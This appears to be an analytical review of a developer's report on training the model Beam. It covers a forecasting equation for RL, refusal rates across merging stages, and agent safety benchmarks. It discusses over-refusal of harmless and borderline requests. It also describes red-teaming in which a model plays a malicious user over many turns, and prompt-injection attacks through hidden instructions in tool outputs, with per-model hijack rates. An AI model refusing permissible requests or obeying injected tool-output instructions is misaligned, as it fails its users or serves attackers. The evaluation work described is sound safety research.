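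Reflection also developed a way to forecast how reinforcement learning will change a behaviour. Let π be the share of responses that show the behaviour, and *g* the number of standard deviations by which its average reward exceeds that of the alternatives. GRPO's advantages average zero within a group, so the behaviour has an average advantage of *g*(1 − π) and the alternatives have −*g*π. Multiplying each advantage by its share of the responses gives a push of *g*π(1 − π) towards the behaviour and an equal push away from the alternatives. The log-odds *L* of the behaviour therefore change at the rate

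$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\,c\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where *c* is a learning constant estimated from one earlier run.

If refusals earn the same reward as the alternatives, *g* is zero and refusals stay as common as they were after SFT, which agrees with Cho and colleagues' theorem. The equation also predicts that rare behaviours are learned slowly. When a behaviour occurs 5% of the time, its log-odds change about a fifth as fast as when it occurs 50% of the time, which is a reason to teach refusals by SFT before rewarding them.

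A related equation for the reward itself predicted gains fairly well across 318 of Reflection's runs, with a correlation of 0.79. Reflection used the equation for behaviour to anticipate faults such as needless formatting, but gives no forecast of how mathematics or coding rewards affect refusals. Like the theorem, the behaviour equation does not account for changes that spread from one kind of prompt to another. For example, training the alignment teacher on tool tasks that required it to ask the user questions made it ask needless ones in ordinary conversation, and Reflection added penalties to correct this.

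### How merging changed refusals

To combine the teachers, Reflection first fine-tuned a student on both sets of SFT data and on responses written by the trained teachers. It then applied on-policy distillation, choosing a teacher for each response based on the task type. The alignment teacher supervised all safety and conversation tasks, and the agentic teacher supervised all mathematics, science, coding and search tasks. Other tasks, such as instruction following, used each teacher half the time.

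Reflection reports how two safety measures changed during reinforcement learning and merging. It gives relative changes, and working back from Beam's final scores produces these estimates:

| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment teacher after SFT | about 86% | about 83% |
| Alignment teacher after reinforcement learning | about 93% | about 74% |
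| Beam after merging | 88.9% | 81.5% |

(The estimates assume that each relative change refers to the previous row.)

Reinforcement learning made the teacher safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The five-to-one ratio of harmful to harmless tasks may be partly responsible, since Kim and colleagues found that a larger share of harmful requests increased over-refusal. Merging then reversed most of the increase in over-refusal and more than half of the safety gain. Beam's rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests is only about three percentage points higher than the teacher's after SFT, and Beam answers slightly fewer harmless requests.

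The drop from 93% to 88.9% is an incomplete transfer rather than erosion in the strict sense, because the student never had the teacher's exact weights. One possible cause is that the student also learned from the agentic teacher, whose listed training tasks don't include safety. Reflection doesn't report results for a merge without the safety tasks or for a single model trained on both teachers' tasks, so its figures can't separate the effects of the data, the merging method and the parallel training order.

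Model size also affected safety results. In early experiments, Reflection enlarged the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or recipe. Over-refusal fell by 48.7%, while the rate of correct responses to harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Developers who test safety training on small models may therefore overestimate how much a large model would over-refuse after the same training.

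Merging preserved most of the agentic teacher's abilities. Beam scored 81.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, compared with the teacher's 80.6%, and 90.0% on GPQA, compared with 90.2%. On DeepSWE, a harder coding test, it scored 40.2%, compared with the teacher's 43.4%.

Choosing teachers by type of task creates a risk that Reflection calls split-braining. The student could behave like the agentic teacher when a prompt looks like coding and like the alignment teacher when it looks like conversation. Reflection tested for this by putting difficult reasoning problems into conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning. But the models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed the behaviour associated with alignment training. The hybrid tests Reflection describes don't cover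 the reverse case, a harmful request presented as an ordinary coding or tool task, which is more important for safety.

### Beam's results in conversation and as an agent

Beam's main safety scores come from Reflection's own test suite, which has 100 human-written conversations for each of 15 kinds of harm. About half are adversarial. Beam refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests and 83.4% of harmful requests with an ambiguous or innocent-looking purpose. It answered 87.7% of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of borderline ones that the testers considered permissible.

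The over-refusal seems mostly limited to sensitive subjects. Beam answered 94.7% of 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the other open models answered between 93.6% and 96.5%.

Reflection also tested 12 other open models, and none did better than Beam on both harmful and harmless requests. The comparison may favour Beam, because its safety rewards came from a judge with a similar scoring rule. The judge seems reasonably reliable, since it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 91.5% of a sample of responses. But it counted any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, even one that withheld the dangerous details.

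In agent tasks, Beam was no longer the safest model. A second language model played a malicious user, starting with a legitimate task and pursuing a harmful goal over up to 15 turns. These scenarios covered 11 of the 15 kinds of harm, leaving out cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Reflection separately measured how often instructions hidden in a tool's output hijacked the agent.

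| Model | Harmful requests in conversation refused or redirected | Agent scenarios with harmful compliance | Successful hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 88.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.1% | 47.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 76.2% | 12.8% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.8% | 9.8% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8% | 13.7% | 0.9% |

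(The first column averages the published rates for each kind of harm. Qwen 3.8 Max has no result for copyright. Lower is better in the last two columns.)

Beam had the highest refusal rate in conversation of all 13 models but only the sixth-lowest rate of harmful compliance as an agent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which refused far less often in conversation, was the safest agent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused most harmful requests in conversation but complied in nearly half the agent scenarios. A model's refusals in conversation are evidently a poor guide to its behaviour with tools, even when its developer has trained it to reason about safety.

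Beam's safety training included agent tasks but consisted mostly of single requests, and the agentic teacher supervised much of the ordinary tool use during merging. Either could explain why Beam's lead in conversation didn't carry over to agent tasks. The models also differ in size, age and training data, so we can't tell from the table which recipe is best for agents.

The 55.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro is far below the 100% that FAR.AI measured on direct harmful requests. Reflection's conversations include adversarial turns and requests with a disguised purpose, which are much harder to refuse than direct requests.

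A short addition to the prompt did more to protect against hidden instructions than the differences between most of these recipes. Reflection told the agent to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any instructions in them. The rate of successful attacks fell from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam and from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. The attack used one fixed template, so someone who adapted the hidden message to the new prompt might succeed more often.
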